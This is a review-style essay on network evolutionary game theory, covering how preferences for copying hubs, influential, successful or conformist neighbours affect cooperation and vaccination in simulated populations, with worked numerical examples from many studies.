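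An earlier model shows more clearly how copying works in this setting. *Preferential imitation of vaccinating behavior can invalidate the targeted subsidy* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2015) simulates 2,000 players who decide before each epidemic season whether to vaccinate. In most of the simulations, vaccinated players have a payoff of −0.5, infected players −1, and unvaccinated players who stay healthy 0. After the season, each player compares itself with a neighbour using the Fermi function, with noise equivalent to K = 0.1. Payoffs do not add up over ties, so there is no need to choose between accumulating and averaging them.

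With these numbers, an unvaccinated player who picks a vaccinated neighbour as a role model copies that neighbour 99.3% of the time after falling ill, but only 0.7% of the time after staying healthy. Vaccination therefore spreads almost entirely through players who have just been ill. Vaccinated players nearly always give up the vaccine if they pick a healthy unvaccinated neighbour as a role model.

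Hubs have more contacts who can infect them, and Zhang and colleagues found that they vaccinated voluntarily more often than players with few ties. Players who look mostly at hubs are therefore more likely to start vaccinating after an illness and less likely to stop after a healthy season. A preference for hubs helps here because hubs have selfish reasons to do what is good for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hub has no selfish reason to cooperate at the outset and may just as well spread defection.

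Zhang and colleagues mainly studied subsidies, where a government pays to vaccinate a small share of the population, either the players with the most ties or players picked at random. The others choose role models according to whether a neighbour received the subsidy, not according to degree. A parameter α sets the strength and direction of this preference, but it works differently from the influence exponent. A subsidised neighbour is e^(4α) times as likely to be chosen as an unsubsidised one. At α = 3, one of the values they examined, this ratio is about 163,000, so players with a subsidised neighbour almost never choose an unsubsidised one.

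When α was positive, subsidising the hubs worked much better than subsidising players at random and almost eliminated the epidemic. When α was 0 or negative, it worked worse than random subsidies. Many hubs would have paid for the vaccine themselves, so subsidising them added little. The remaining players, who had few ties and a low risk of infection, seldom vaccinated and, at negative α, mostly copied one another. When α was below −2, subsidising about 3% to 8% of the players could make the epidemic larger than no subsidy.

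The targeted policy subsidises the hubs, although this does not test degree-weighted choice. With a 5% subsidy, it covered everybody with 13 or more ties. The policy's success depends on whether other players imitate those hubs, which a planner would have to find out before relying on it.

Degree weighting can also apply to helping instead of imitation. In *Enhancement of cooperation by giving high-degree neighbors more help* (2018), a cooperator gives more help to neighbours with a larger k^α. Cooperation on a BA network of 5,000 players again peaked at a particular value of α. The two peaks may have different causes, because the weights in this model change what hubs earn, whereas in degree-weighted choice they change how often neighbours consult hubs.

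More recent models tend to weight the choice of role model by other qualities, such as reputation in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*. In *Environmental feedback promotes cooperation*, players are more likely to imitate neighbours with higher fitness (success in the game), and cooperation affects the quality of the environment, which in turn affects fitness. This feedback raised cooperation because players preferred to imitate fitter neighbours. Such rules can work on a square grid, where degree-weighted choice makes no difference, but they do not help resolve the disagreement over negative α, which remains as it was in 2009. No direct replication of the three founding simulations appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

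## Why too much weight on hubs can harm cooperation

A moderate preference for hubs helps cooperation partly because it leads hubs to consult one another, so that a rich cooperating hub can convert a poor defecting one. But a defecting hub starts out rich and becomes poor only after its neighbours have copied it. If other hubs consult it before then, they learn to defect, and a larger α makes them consult it sooner.

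### Two hubs, one of them defecting

A simulation in *Diversity-optimized cooperation on complex networks* produced both outcomes from the same starting point. Players played the public goods game with an enhancement factor of 1.2 on a network with two neighbouring hubs, one with 103 ties and the other with 99. At the start, only the larger hub defected.

At α = 1, the defecting hub's cooperating neighbours copied it and stopped contributing, so its payoff fell and it switched to cooperation. At α = 6, the cooperating hub copied the defecting hub while the defecting hub's payoff was still high. Defection then spread to nearly the whole network.

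The formula for degree-weighted choice explains the difference. Suppose that all the other players near the hubs have four ties, and that each of the defecting hub's low-degree neighbours has only one hub among its neighbours. The chances of consulting the defecting hub in a given round are then:

| α | Low-degree neighbour | Cooperating hub | Cooperating hub's average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% | 99 rounds |
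| 1 | 90% | 21% | 5 rounds |
| 6 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 1 round |

At α = 1, almost all the low-degree neighbours have consulted the defecting hub by the time the other hub does. At α = 6, everyone consults it in the first round, before it has lost any cooperating neighbours.

A very large α also makes it hard to recover from the mistake. At α = 1, a low-degree neighbour consults one of its other neighbours in about 10% of rounds, and may find a cooperator who earns more. At α = 6, it does so about once in 100 million rounds. Once both hubs defect, their neighbours see almost only defectors and each hub almost always consults the other, so it no longer matters how little the hubs earn.

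The test used one pair of hubs, one enhancement factor and the worst possible position for a defector, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but not how often it does. The mechanism does favour defection, though. When a cooperating hub and a defecting hub start with similar neighbourhoods, the defecting hub earns more at first, so hubs that meet early will tend to both end up defecting.

In *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008) found a similar sequence in a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Some players were "distinguished", meaning they were 100 times as likely as the others to pass on their strategy at the same payoffs. With probability p, a distinguished player tried to convert a distant distinguished player instead of a neighbour. Within about 100 rounds, distinguished defectors had ruined their own neighbourhoods,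 and distinguished cooperators then converted these defectors.

With b = 2 and 12% of players distinguished, cooperation was highest when p was about 0.03. At lower values, isolated distinguished cooperators often died out by chance before they could convert other influential players. At higher values, the population behaved more like a well-mixed one, in which defection wins. Because p affects only the contact between influential players, this peak is clearer evidence of that contact's effect than a peak in α, which also changes how quickly hubs convert their low-degree neighbours.

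The rate at which hubs reconsider their own strategy matters as well. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, describe how cooperation takes over a "double star", which consists of two neighbouring hubs with their own followers:

1. One hub becomes a cooperator.
2. Its followers copy it.
3. The other hub copies the first.
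4. The second hub's followers copy it in turn.

If a hub copies a defecting follower before step 2 or step 4 is complete, the process fails. When Meng and colleagues let players reconsider at a rate inversely proportional to their degree, hubs kept their strategies for longer. Cooperation could then succeed at a lower benefit-to-cost ratio in networks with hubs than in networks without them. When all players reconsidered equally often, networks with hubs needed a higher ratio than networks without them. These results are for averaged payoffs and weak selection, where payoffs only slightly change the chance of being copied.

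Under degree-weighted choice, a hub reconsiders its strategy once a round whatever the value of α, but α determines how likely it is to consult each neighbour. In the example above, the smaller hub consults a low-degree neighbour in 79% of rounds at α = 1 and almost never at α = 6. A higher α therefore makes a cooperating hub less likely to copy its defecting followers, which protects its cooperation provided that the other hub cooperates too.

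### Ties between hubs

If the timing of contact between hubs matters, the number of ties between them should matter too. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) tested this in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, using uniform choice and accumulated payoffs. They took BA networks of 1,024 players and repeatedly swapped the ends of ties, which leaves every player's degree unchanged. For each network, they multiplied the degrees at the two ends of every tie, added up the products, and expressed the sum as a share of its largest possible value. This share is high when hubs are mostly neighbours of other hubs.

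Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was highest when this share was between about 0.35 and 0.45. As it rose further, more hubs defected. So the same hubs, with the same number of ties, can support either cooperation or defection, depending on the arrangement.

Too little contact between hubs can also harm cooperation. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) found that isolating the hubs from one another reduced cooperation. The players between the hubs kept changing strategy and shielded a defecting hub from the cooperating hubs that could have converted it.

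These two results are consistent with cooperation peaking at an intermediate α, since raising α on a fixed network makes hubs give more weight to the hubs they are already tied to. The results also suggest that the best α for cooperation is lower where hubs have many ties to one another. Simulations on BA networks alone can't test this.

### Holding the hubs' strategies fixed

Du and colleagues directly tested their finding that cooperation at positive α depends heavily on the hubs, and it held up. They made the five best-connected of their 1,000 players always cooperate or always defect, and ran the simulation at both positive and negative α.

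By the estimate for BA networks used earlier, the five fixed players have roughly 400 ties in total. Suppose one of their neighbours has eight ties, one to a hub with 100 ties and the others to players with eight. This neighbour consults the hub in 64% of rounds at α = 1, 12.5% under uniform choice and 1.1% at α = −1. The fixed players should therefore have much less influence at negative α.

However, fixing a hub's strategy removes part of the feedback, because an ordinary defecting hub may switch once it has become poor. The test is good evidence of how far the hubs' influence reaches, but it probably exaggerates the lasting damage that a defecting hub would do at moderate α.

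Fixing hubs is also effective in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In *Pinning control of social fairness in the Ultimatum game* (2022), holding only the largest hub to a fair strategy was enough to make a population of 10,000 highly fair. Fixing one player had about the same effect as fixing 25 players with a tenth as many ties each. Those 25 players have two and a half times as many ties in total, so a tie seems to have more effect when it belongs to a hub.

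The hubs' starting strategies can affect cooperation even when nobody prefers to copy hubs. Chen, Fu and Wang, in *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 3,000 players on BA networks with accumulated payoffs and uniform choice. They placed the initial defectors at random, in the best-connected positions or in the least-connected ones. When more than half of the players started as defectors and held the best-connected positions, cooperators died out at every b. When a small number of cooperators held those positions, cooperation stayed high at almost any b.

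Chen and colleagues obtained their result by assigning a strategy to a large share of the population, but on some networks a single player can be enough to change the outcome. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, defection spread through all 2,001 players once a defector occupied the only large hub. Cooperation did better on networks with several hubs, because cooperating hubs could support one another.

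### Sudden jumps in cooperation

The strategies of a few players can also change the cooperation level long after a simulation has settled. Kim, Trusina and colleagues showed this in *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* in 2002, four years before Ren and colleagues proposed degree-weighted choice. In the 2002 model, 1,024 players were on a square grid where each had eight neighbours, with a few random long-distance ties added. One player also had one-way links to about a fifth of the others. They could see and copy this player, but it received nothing from them and couldn't copy them.

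Kim and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma with averaged payoffs. Each player copied its highest-earning neighbour and chose a strategy at random about once in 1,000 rounds. At b = 1.3, cooperation was stable at roughly 76% of players without the influential player, but adding that player made cooperation repeatedly collapse and recover.

The collapses began when the influential player was a defector that happened to have many cooperating neighbours. With six cooperating neighbours, it averaged 6 × 1.3/8 = 0.975, less than the 1 earned by a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. With seven, it averaged 1.14, more than any cooperator can earn, and the players who could see it all copied it. Defection then spread to their neighbours.

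The recovery was slower than the collapse, with the remaining shortfall shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 every 4.4 rounds. Some collapses came within about eight rounds of the previous one, while the rest came after an average of nearly 1,000 rounds, or nearly 2,000 without long-distance ties.

The influential player didn't need to change strategy to cause a collapse. When Kim and colleagues made it defect permanently, the pattern remained the same. Cooperators only had to gather around it and raise its payoff. The collapses were rarer and milder when players updated in random order instead of all at once, so simultaneous copying accounts for part of their severity.

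In *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, Holme, Trusina and colleagues extended this work to two-way ties and accumulated payoffs. Their networks came from two online communities, a record of emails and a karate club. Cooperation stayed near one level for a long time, then jumped to another, with brief spikes in between.

To find the cause, the researchers switched one player's strategy at a time and let the network settle again. In one of the online communities, the players whose switches had the largest effect on the cooperation level all had at least 111 ties. But only about half of the ten best-connected players were among them at any given moment. A hub's importance therefore depends on what its neighbours are doing as well as its degree.

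They then altered the ties between hubs in BA networks of 20,000 players. Removing ties among a small number of hubs produced jumps between levels similar to those on the real networks. Adding every missing tie among the hubs eliminated the lasting levels but made the spikes larger and longer. When hubs strongly influence each other, the whole population therefore moves together, and a very large α has a similar effect wherever hubs are neighbours.

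Ren and colleagues found jumps under degree-weighted choice itself. In the snowdrift game with r = 0.5 and α = 5, cooperation was usually high but sometimes dropped suddenly and then recovered gradually. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 and α = 1, cooperation was usually low and sometimes rose in sudden bursts, which soon faded. (The abstract of their paper has the two games the wrong way round, but the plotted runs and the main text agree.)

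They attribute both kinds of jump to hubs that change strategy. A worked example shows why the drops in the snowdrift game are so abrupt. Suppose a hub with 20 cooperating neighbours switches to defection, and each neighbour has three other cooperating neighbours with four ties each. The hub now earns an average of 1.5 per tie and each neighbour 0.875. At α = 5 and K = 0.1, more than 99% of the neighbours copy the hub in the next round, and the hub's payoff drops to 0.

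The recovery takes longer because the followers do well until defection spreads beyond the hub's own neighbours. If the hub returns to cooperation, it averages only 0.5 among its 20 defecting followers. Each follower averages 1.5 as long as its other three neighbours cooperate, so it practically never copies the hub back. Once those three defect too, the follower averages 0.375 and copies the hub 78% of the time.

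The bursts in the prisoner's dilemma fade for a similar reason. A defector with two ties averages 0.75 from a cooperating hub alone. The hub averages more than that only if more than three-quarters of its neighbours cooperate, so few of its low-degree neighbours have reason to keep copying it.

Averaged payoffs give hubs little protection, so at α = 5 a cooperating hub probably keeps its strategy for long periods because it mostly consults another cooperating hub.

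These jumps suggest that degree-weighted choice itself makes the population sensitive to its hubs. When Tomassini and colleagues switched up to five hubs under averaged payoffs, they found no noticeable effect, but their players didn't prefer hubs as role models. The comparison is imperfect, since the two studies also used different adoption rules and numbers of players.

### Fluctuations when players avoid hubs

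At negative α, where hubs have little influence, Ren and colleagues found continual fluctuations instead of jumps, and the slow fluctuations were larger than the fast ones. They measured this with the power spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency f. If the strength is proportional to 1/f^φ, then φ = 0 means successive values are unrelated, and φ = 2 describes a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random change.

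In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.0 and α = −1, they measured φ = 1.06, close to the intermediate case known as 1/f noise. In 1/f noise, fluctuations that take 1,000 rounds are about ten times as strong as those that take 100. The snowdrift game with r = 0.5 gave a similar result, although the text and the plot's caption give different values of α (−1 and −5).

Ren and colleagues argue that hubs with fixed strategies would break up these long correlations, so the correlations appear when hubs lose their influence. Another possibility is that players at negative α change strategy on very different time scales. Some belong to pairs that rarely consult anyone else, as in the last section, while others do so every few rounds. Many independent fluctuations of widely varying duration can add up to 1/f noise without any coordination between players. One measured slope per game is not enough to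 decide between these explanations.

### Differences between runs

When a few players determine the outcome, their initial strategies become a matter of luck. The voter model, which ignores payoffs, gives an idea of the size of this effect. There the chance that cooperation takes over equals the cooperators' initial share of the long-run weight. If every player starts as a cooperator with probability one half, this share averages 0.5, and its standard deviation from run to run is

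½ √(Σ w_i²)

where w_i is player i's long-run weight and the weights add up to 1. For the BA network of 5,000 players, the approximate degree distribution gives 0.01 under uniform choice and about 0.06 at α = 1, though the second figure probably overstates the weight of the largest hubs. As α becomes very large, two neighbouring hubs hold nearly all the weight and the figure rises to 0.35.

In this extreme case, both hubs start as cooperators in a quarter of the runs, both start as defectors in another quarter, and they start with different strategies in the remaining half. If payoffs mattered and the defecting hub's strategy always prevailed when the two differed, because that hub has the higher payoff at first, cooperation would prevail in only a quarter of the runs. Real simulations are more complicated, since separate regions may follow different hubs, but this arithmetic shows how a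 large α can both lower average cooperation and make single runs less predictable.

Du and colleagues' runs are consistent with this. At large α, they distinguished four types of time course for the share of cooperators. A falling average could mean that each run has somewhat fewer cooperators or that more runs end in almost complete defection. The two-hub test makes the second explanation more plausible at very large α.

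Runs can also end very differently from one another in other models with hubs. Tomassini and colleagues plotted 40 runs of the prisoner's dilemma at b = 1.8, in which players copied their highest-earning neighbour. Cooperation fell at the start of every run, and in about a fifth of them it never recovered. In Manfredi and colleagues' public goods game, every run on a BA network ended in complete cooperation or complete defection once players gave some weight to conformity. The average cooperation level therefore equalled the probability of ending in full cooperation. With strong conformity, this probability stayed near 50% for every enhancement factor from 3 to 5.

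## Other rules that give players unequal influence

A hub in a BA network plays more games than other players, more neighbours consult it, and under degree-weighted choice each neighbour consults it more often. Because these differences occur together, the simulations described so far cannot show whether cooperation needs hubs or only needs players to copy some neighbours much more than others. Other models give players unequal influence for reasons unrelated to degree, often on grids where everybody has the same number of neighbours. Cooperation usually rises in these models too, so hubs are not necessary. Several of the models suggest that influential players help cooperation most when their neighbours copy them quickly and when the influential players themselves respond to payoffs.

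### Influence as a fixed trait

In 2007, Szolnoki and Szabó, in *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, gave some players a greater ability to pass on their strategies. Their players occupied a square grid or a Kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, where everybody also has four neighbours. Each player picks a neighbour y uniformly at random and copies it with probability

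w_y / (1 + exp[(own payoff − y's payoff)/K])

A player copies a chosen neighbour y with a probability equal to the Fermi function multiplied by w_y, the neighbour's "teaching activity". Some players, chosen at random, have a teaching activity of 1 and the others have a smaller value w, and these values stay fixed for the whole simulation. If w is 0.1 and payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is 50% when the neighbour's teaching activity is 1 and 5% when it is 0.1.

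On the Kagome lattice, with b = 1.03 and K = 0.5, cooperation peaked when about half of the players were weak teachers. When w was small enough, defectors died out. If all players teach weakly, the outcome is the same as if all teach fully, but takes longer to reach.

Szolnoki and Szabó also tried a version in which the factor w depended on the player doing the copying, so that some players learned slowly. Cooperation hardly changed, whereas unequal teaching had raised it. This is surprising because, by the voter-model argument given earlier, a player's long-run weight on these lattices is proportional to its teaching activity in the original version and inversely proportional to its learning speed in this one. With w = 0.1, half of the players have ten times the long-run weight of the rest in both versions.

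Unequal long-run weight is therefore not enough. Neighbours copy a full teacher quickly, so its payoff soon depends on how well its strategy does among its followers. They copy a slow learner no more readily than they copy anyone else, and a slow learner is also slow to give up a strategy that does badly. This probably explains the difference, although Szolnoki and Szabó found no simple explanation.

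The closest test of degree against mere inequality is by Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2008), in *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*. They applied unequal teaching to BA networks with an average degree of 4 and averaged payoffs, so hubs did not earn more just by playing more games. With K = 0.1, the results were:

| Teaching activity | Cooperators survived up to |
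|---|---|
| The same for everybody | b = 1.09 |
| Weak for about half of the players, chosen at random | b = 1.26 |
| Proportional to degree | b = 2, the highest value studied |

Random inequality in influence helped cooperation, and inequality that followed degree helped much more. In both cases, cooperators were more common among the influential players than in the whole population, as they were when hubs had the advantage of accumulated payoffs. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that the same feedback operates in all three cases, weakening influential defectors once their neighbours copy them.

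The comparison does not isolate the effect of degree, however, because the degree-based version also made influence far more unequal. The networks had at least 100,000 players, so by the estimate used earlier the largest hub had about 630 ties. A player with two ties then had about 0.3% of that hub's teaching activity. A cleaner test would assign the same teaching activities to players at random.

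The paper also describes the copying step in two ways, with different consequences. In its list of steps, a random player picks a random neighbour as a possible teacher. At equal payoffs, the player is then five times as likely to copy a neighbour with 20 ties as one with four, just as under degree-weighted choice at α = 1. But the player copies someone in far fewer rounds than under degree-weighted choice. A hub whose neighbours average eight ties would accept a strategy at most about once in 80 rounds, so hubs keep their strategies for much longer. Elsewhere the paper says that strategies can pass along each tie with the same probability in both directions. That is true only if the teacher is picked before the learner, in which case hubs would have no more long-run weight than other players.

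*Enhancement of cooperation through conformity-driven reproductive ability* (2018) describes a model that combines a player's own degree with the degrees of others into a quantity called collective influence. When only immediate neighbours are counted, it is (k_i − 1) Σ (k_l − 1), summed over those neighbours. This is nearly the same as k_i Σ k_l, the long-run weight under degree-weighted choice at α = 1. However, the model assumes that collective influence affects how well a player teaches, whereas the long-run weight follows from whom players choose to copy.

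### Unequal status on a grid

More unequal influence can raise cooperation even when nobody has more ties than anybody else. Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, gave each of 90,000 players on a square grid a fixed status, 1 + ξ, which multiplied its payoffs. In each game, both players used the lower of their two values, so the game remained a prisoner's dilemma. They compared three ways of drawing the values at random, all with the same average:

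| Distribution of status | Median status | Top 1% have at least | Cooperators died out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | b = 1.01 |
| Uniform | 1 | 1.98 | b = 1.20 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 4.6 | b = 1.28 |
| Power law | 0.41 | 9 | b = 1.34 |

Cooperation survived greater temptation when status was more unequal. The stakes of each game equal the lower of the two players' statuses, so a player with status 9 whose neighbours all have status 0.41 plays every game at 0.41. The high-status player has an advantage because each neighbour plays for its highest possible stakes with this player, and often for less with others. High-status players therefore tend to earn more than their neighbours, who then copy them.

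The advantage depended on high-status players being scattered. When Perc and Szolnoki drew status values from a uniform distribution but made them similar among nearby players, the highest b at which cooperators survived fell almost linearly as the areas of similar status grew. With large areas, cooperators did only slightly better than when all players had equal status. A high-status defector weakens itself by turning its neighbours into defectors, but not if other high-status players nearby keep their strategies. The harm from too many ties between hubs may be a special case of the harm from too much contact between influential players, whatever makes them influential.

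### Influence by degree difference

Degree might also matter by comparison, if players look to neighbours whose position differs from their own. Buesser and Tomassini (2012), in *Supercooperation in Evolutionary Games on Correlated Weighted Networks*, gave the tie between players i and j the weight

(|k_i² − k_j²| + 1)^γ

and let players pick neighbours in proportion to these weights. A positive γ favours neighbours with a very different degree, a negative γ favours similar ones, and γ = 0 gives uniform choice. For the player with four ties whose neighbours have 20, 4, 2 and 2 ties, the chances are:

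| Rule | Neighbour with 20 ties | Neighbour with 4 ties | Each neighbour with 2 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Degree-weighted, α = 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Degree difference, γ = 1 | 0.93 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Degree difference, γ = −1 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

Buesser and Tomassini used BA networks of 2,000 players with an average degree of 8, accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. They averaged the cooperation level over the full parameter range of the prisoner's dilemma, with T from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0. In most of their simulations the weights also changed the payoffs of the games, but in one variant the weights represented only trust and affected only the choice of whom to copy.

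Average cooperation was about 0.15 without weights. It approached 0.5 in the trust variant with positive γ and reached 0.6 when the weights also affected payoffs, so most of the gain came from the choice of role model. Negative γ left almost no cooperation in the trust variant.

This seems to support degree-weighted choice only in part, because low-degree players consult hubs under both rules but hubs themselves behave very differently. In the earlier example of two neighbouring hubs with 20 ties each, one hub consults the other 34% of the time under degree-weighted choice at α = 1. Under the difference rule at γ = 1, it does so about once in 7,500 rounds. If the other hub has 100 ties, the 20-tie hub consults it 56% of the time, while the 100-tie hub consults the 20-tie hub only about 1% of the time. Cooperation can thus do very well without hubs of similar size consulting one another.

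Some contact between hubs probably still helps cooperation. Buesser and Tomassini simulated a small network of two hubs and 36 other players, each tied to one hub or both, and found more cooperation when the hubs were neighbours. They explained that a defecting hub can copy a cooperating one directly and then needs cooperating neighbours to sustain its payoff, and that the neighbours both hubs share are the most likely to cooperate already. The benefit disappeared with about 13 or more shared neighbours, because both hubs then had similar mixtures of cooperators and defectors around them.

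*Preferential selection based on degree difference in the spatial prisoner's dilemma games* (2017) also found that cooperation suffers when players prefer neighbours of similar degree. Strengthening a preference for large differences raised cooperation up to a point, then lowered it. Both results held on BA networks and on random networks, where degrees vary much less. On random networks, Buesser and Tomassini likewise found that weights raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from almost nothing to roughly the level of an unweighted BA network. The difference rule therefore works without extreme hubs, although it worked best on networks that had them. Neither study had evidence that people prefer neighbours whose degree differs from their own.

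### Influence by success

Players may find it easier to see how well their neighbours are doing than how many ties those neighbours have. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Preferential selection promotes cooperation in a spatial public goods game*, placed players on a square grid and made the chance of picking a neighbour proportional to exp(A × payoff), where A ≥ 0 sets the strength of the preference for successful neighbours. This preference raised cooperation over a wide range of enhancement factors, and cooperators formed larger clusters as A increased.

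Qiang, Zhang and Huang (2023), in *Towards preferential selection in the prisoner's dilemma game*, mixed this rule with uniform choice. A player with k neighbours picks neighbour j with probability

ε · exp(Π_j) / Σ exp(Π_l) + (1 − ε)/k

where Π_j is the neighbour's accumulated payoff and the sum covers all k neighbours. At ε = 0 the choice is uniform, and at ε = 1 it depends only on payoffs. If four neighbours earned 4, 2, 1 and 1, the player picks the most successful one 25% of the time at ε = 0, 53% at ε = 0.5 and 81% at ε = 1.

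They simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, starting from a prepared arrangement of cooperators and defectors with b = 1.1. Cooperators died out at ε = 0, coexisted with defectors at ε = 0.5, and dominated at ε = 1. Cooperation also increased with ε on random networks, both when every player had four neighbours and when degrees varied moderately.

At a straight border between cooperators and defectors on the grid, each defector has one cooperating neighbour, who earns 3, and three defecting neighbours, who earn 1.1, 1.1 and 0. The defector picks the cooperator 25% of the time under uniform choice and 74% of the time at ε = 1. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours, who earn 4, 3 and 3, so at ε = 1 it picks the defector only 3% of the time. Cooperators therefore gain ground faster and lose it more slowly than under uniform choice.

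This rule uses payoffs twice, to decide whom a player consults and then whether it copies. Under degree-weighted choice, neighbours keep consulting a hub even when its strategy is failing. Here success is temporary, so no player has a permanent advantage. Cooperation can evidently benefit from unequal influence even if the influential players change from round to round. Influence based on age lasts longer than influence based on payoff. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Age-related preferential selection can promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, weighted the choice by neighbours' ages and found that a stronger age-based preference helped cooperators form large clusters.

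### Influence by history

In Wu and colleagues' model of dynamic preferential selection, described earlier, a player becomes more likely to consult a neighbour after copying it and less likely after choosing not to. The 90,000 players were on a square grid, with ties randomly rewired in some versions, and everybody always had four neighbours. With a tenth of the ties rewired, cooperators survived at every b between 1 and 2, and cooperation was almost the same whether the weights changed by 1%, 10% or 30% at a time. On the regular grid, a change of 1% helped cooperation only when b was below about 1.5 and slightly reduced it above that, while larger changes helped throughout.

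Wu and colleagues also had each player play a game with itself, so a cooperator always earned at least 1. This makes cooperation easier, so their values of b are not comparable with those in most other studies. Their comparison with uniform choice is still fair because they included self-play there too.

They suggest that pairs of players come to consult each other almost exclusively. If both cooperate, they form a stable core that neighbours can join. The simulations support this, since the weights came to differ enormously and a lasting share of the cooperators never changed strategy over long periods. Under uniform choice, every cooperator eventually switched. These pairs resemble the isolated pairs that strongly negative α may create on BA networks, but they arise from copying rather than from degrees fixed at the start.

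The weights belong to pairs of players, so success with one neighbour does not help a player influence the others. In *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2008), by contrast, each success increases a player's influence over all its neighbours. Players are placed on a square grid, and a player's teaching activity rises by a fixed amount whenever a neighbour copies it. Large differences in influence emerge on their own, and they support cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Cooperation is highest at a particular size of increase.

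A rule that raises a player's teaching activity after a neighbour copies them is much closer to preferential attachment than degree-weighted choice is, because a player who has been copied becomes more likely to be copied again. Perc and Szolnoki point out in their review that teaching activity rises whether the player passed on cooperation or defection, so the advantage for cooperators must come from the feedback after the copying.

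### Hubs that follow the majority

Having many followers may not help if the influential player is itself a follower. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, made some players conformists, who ignore payoffs and tend to adopt the most common strategy among their neighbours. A conformist with k neighbours, n of whom share its present strategy, switches with probability

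1 / (1 + exp[(n − k/2)/K])

With K = 0.1, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours will almost certainly defect if only eight of them cooperate and keep cooperating if 12 do, whatever its payoff. A hub that has just copied a cooperating hub but still has few cooperating neighbours will therefore defect the next time it updates its strategy.

The simulations used BA networks of 10,000 players with averaged payoffs and T = 1.1. Choosing the conformists at random raised cooperation if there were enough of them. Choosing mainly low-degree players raised it further, while choosing mainly hubs gave less cooperation than a random choice. The order was the same on random networks with less variation in degree. When everybody conforms, payoffs no longer matter and neither strategy has an advantage, so the rise in cooperation as the share of conformists nears 100% is not evidence that conformity favours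 cooperation.

Szolnoki and Perc repeated the test on a square grid where players differed in teaching activity instead of degree. Cooperation was again higher when the weak teachers conformed than when the strong ones did, so their conclusion applies to influential players, not just to hubs. It also fits the difference between teaching and learning in the 2007 model, because in both cases cooperation benefits when influential players give up strategies with low payoffs.

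In the public goods game of Manfredi and colleagues, a player i who puts a weight v on payoffs and the rest on conformity copies its role model with probability

v · (payoff part) + (1 − v) · (share of i's neighbourhood using the role model's strategy)

where the neighbourhood includes player i. The payoff part follows proportional imitation. Consider a cooperating hub that earns more than any of its 20 neighbours and has v = 0.5. Without conformity it would never switch. With conformity, if five neighbours defect, it picks a defector a quarter of the time and copies it with probability 0.5 × 5/21, so it switches in about 3% of rounds. If 15 neighbours defect, this rises to 27%.

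On a ring of 1,000 players with four neighbours each, moderate or strong conformity tended to help cooperation at enhancement factors of 3 and above. It eliminated isolated defectors who had survived by exploiting the cooperators around them. On BA networks, conformity removed the protection that high payoffs had given to cooperating hubs. When players' weights v were spread evenly between 0 and 1, cooperation was much lower than without conformity at an enhancement factor of 3, and the two levels matched only at a factor of 5. On a small-world network, a ring with a few rewired ties, average cooperation hardly changed.

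The results on BA networks differ from those of Szolnoki and Perc, who found that randomly chosen conformists help cooperation. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies calculated payoffs. Manfredi and colleagues used accumulated payoffs, which already make hubs very stable, so conformity had a lot of stability to undermine. Szolnoki and Perc used averaged payoffs, which don't give hubs this stability. Earlier studies reviewed by Manfredi and colleagues also found that conformity can harm cooperation on networks with hubs, but that averaging payoffs or making hubs conform less can prevent this.

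### Copying members of successful groups

Groups can also have unequal influence. In *When groups attract* (2026), Wang, Yi and colleagues studied public goods games among players who each belong to one or more groups. A player chooses one of its groups, then copies a member of that group. Under the group-biased rule, the player is more likely to choose a group with a high average payoff, then picks a member at random. Under the individual-biased rule, it chooses the group at random and prefers members with high payoffs. A combined rule applies both preferences.

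These rules have different effects because defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, but groups with more cooperators earn more on average. Take two groups of four with an enhancement factor of 2 and a cost of 1. In a group with three cooperators, each cooperator earns 0.5, the defector earns 1.5 and the average is 0.75. In a group with one cooperator, the average is only 0.25. A player who chooses the more successful group and copies a random member copies a cooperator three times out of four, while a player who copies the most successful individual copies the defector in that group.

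Wang and colleagues derived the enhancement factor above which cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run, assuming weak selection and occasional random changes of strategy. Dividing this factor by the group size gives a threshold that can be compared across groups. The game is a dilemma only when this ratio is below 1. If every player belongs to h groups of g members and the population is large, the approximate thresholds are:

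| Preference for | Threshold | With h = 2 and g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful groups | h/(h + g − 1) | 0.40 |
| Successful groups and individuals | (hg + h)/(hg + h + g − 1) | 0.77 |
| Successful individuals | 1 | 1 |

In the example, copying from successful groups favours cooperation once the enhancement factor exceeds 1.6, while preferring to copy successful individuals favours it only above 4, where players already get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

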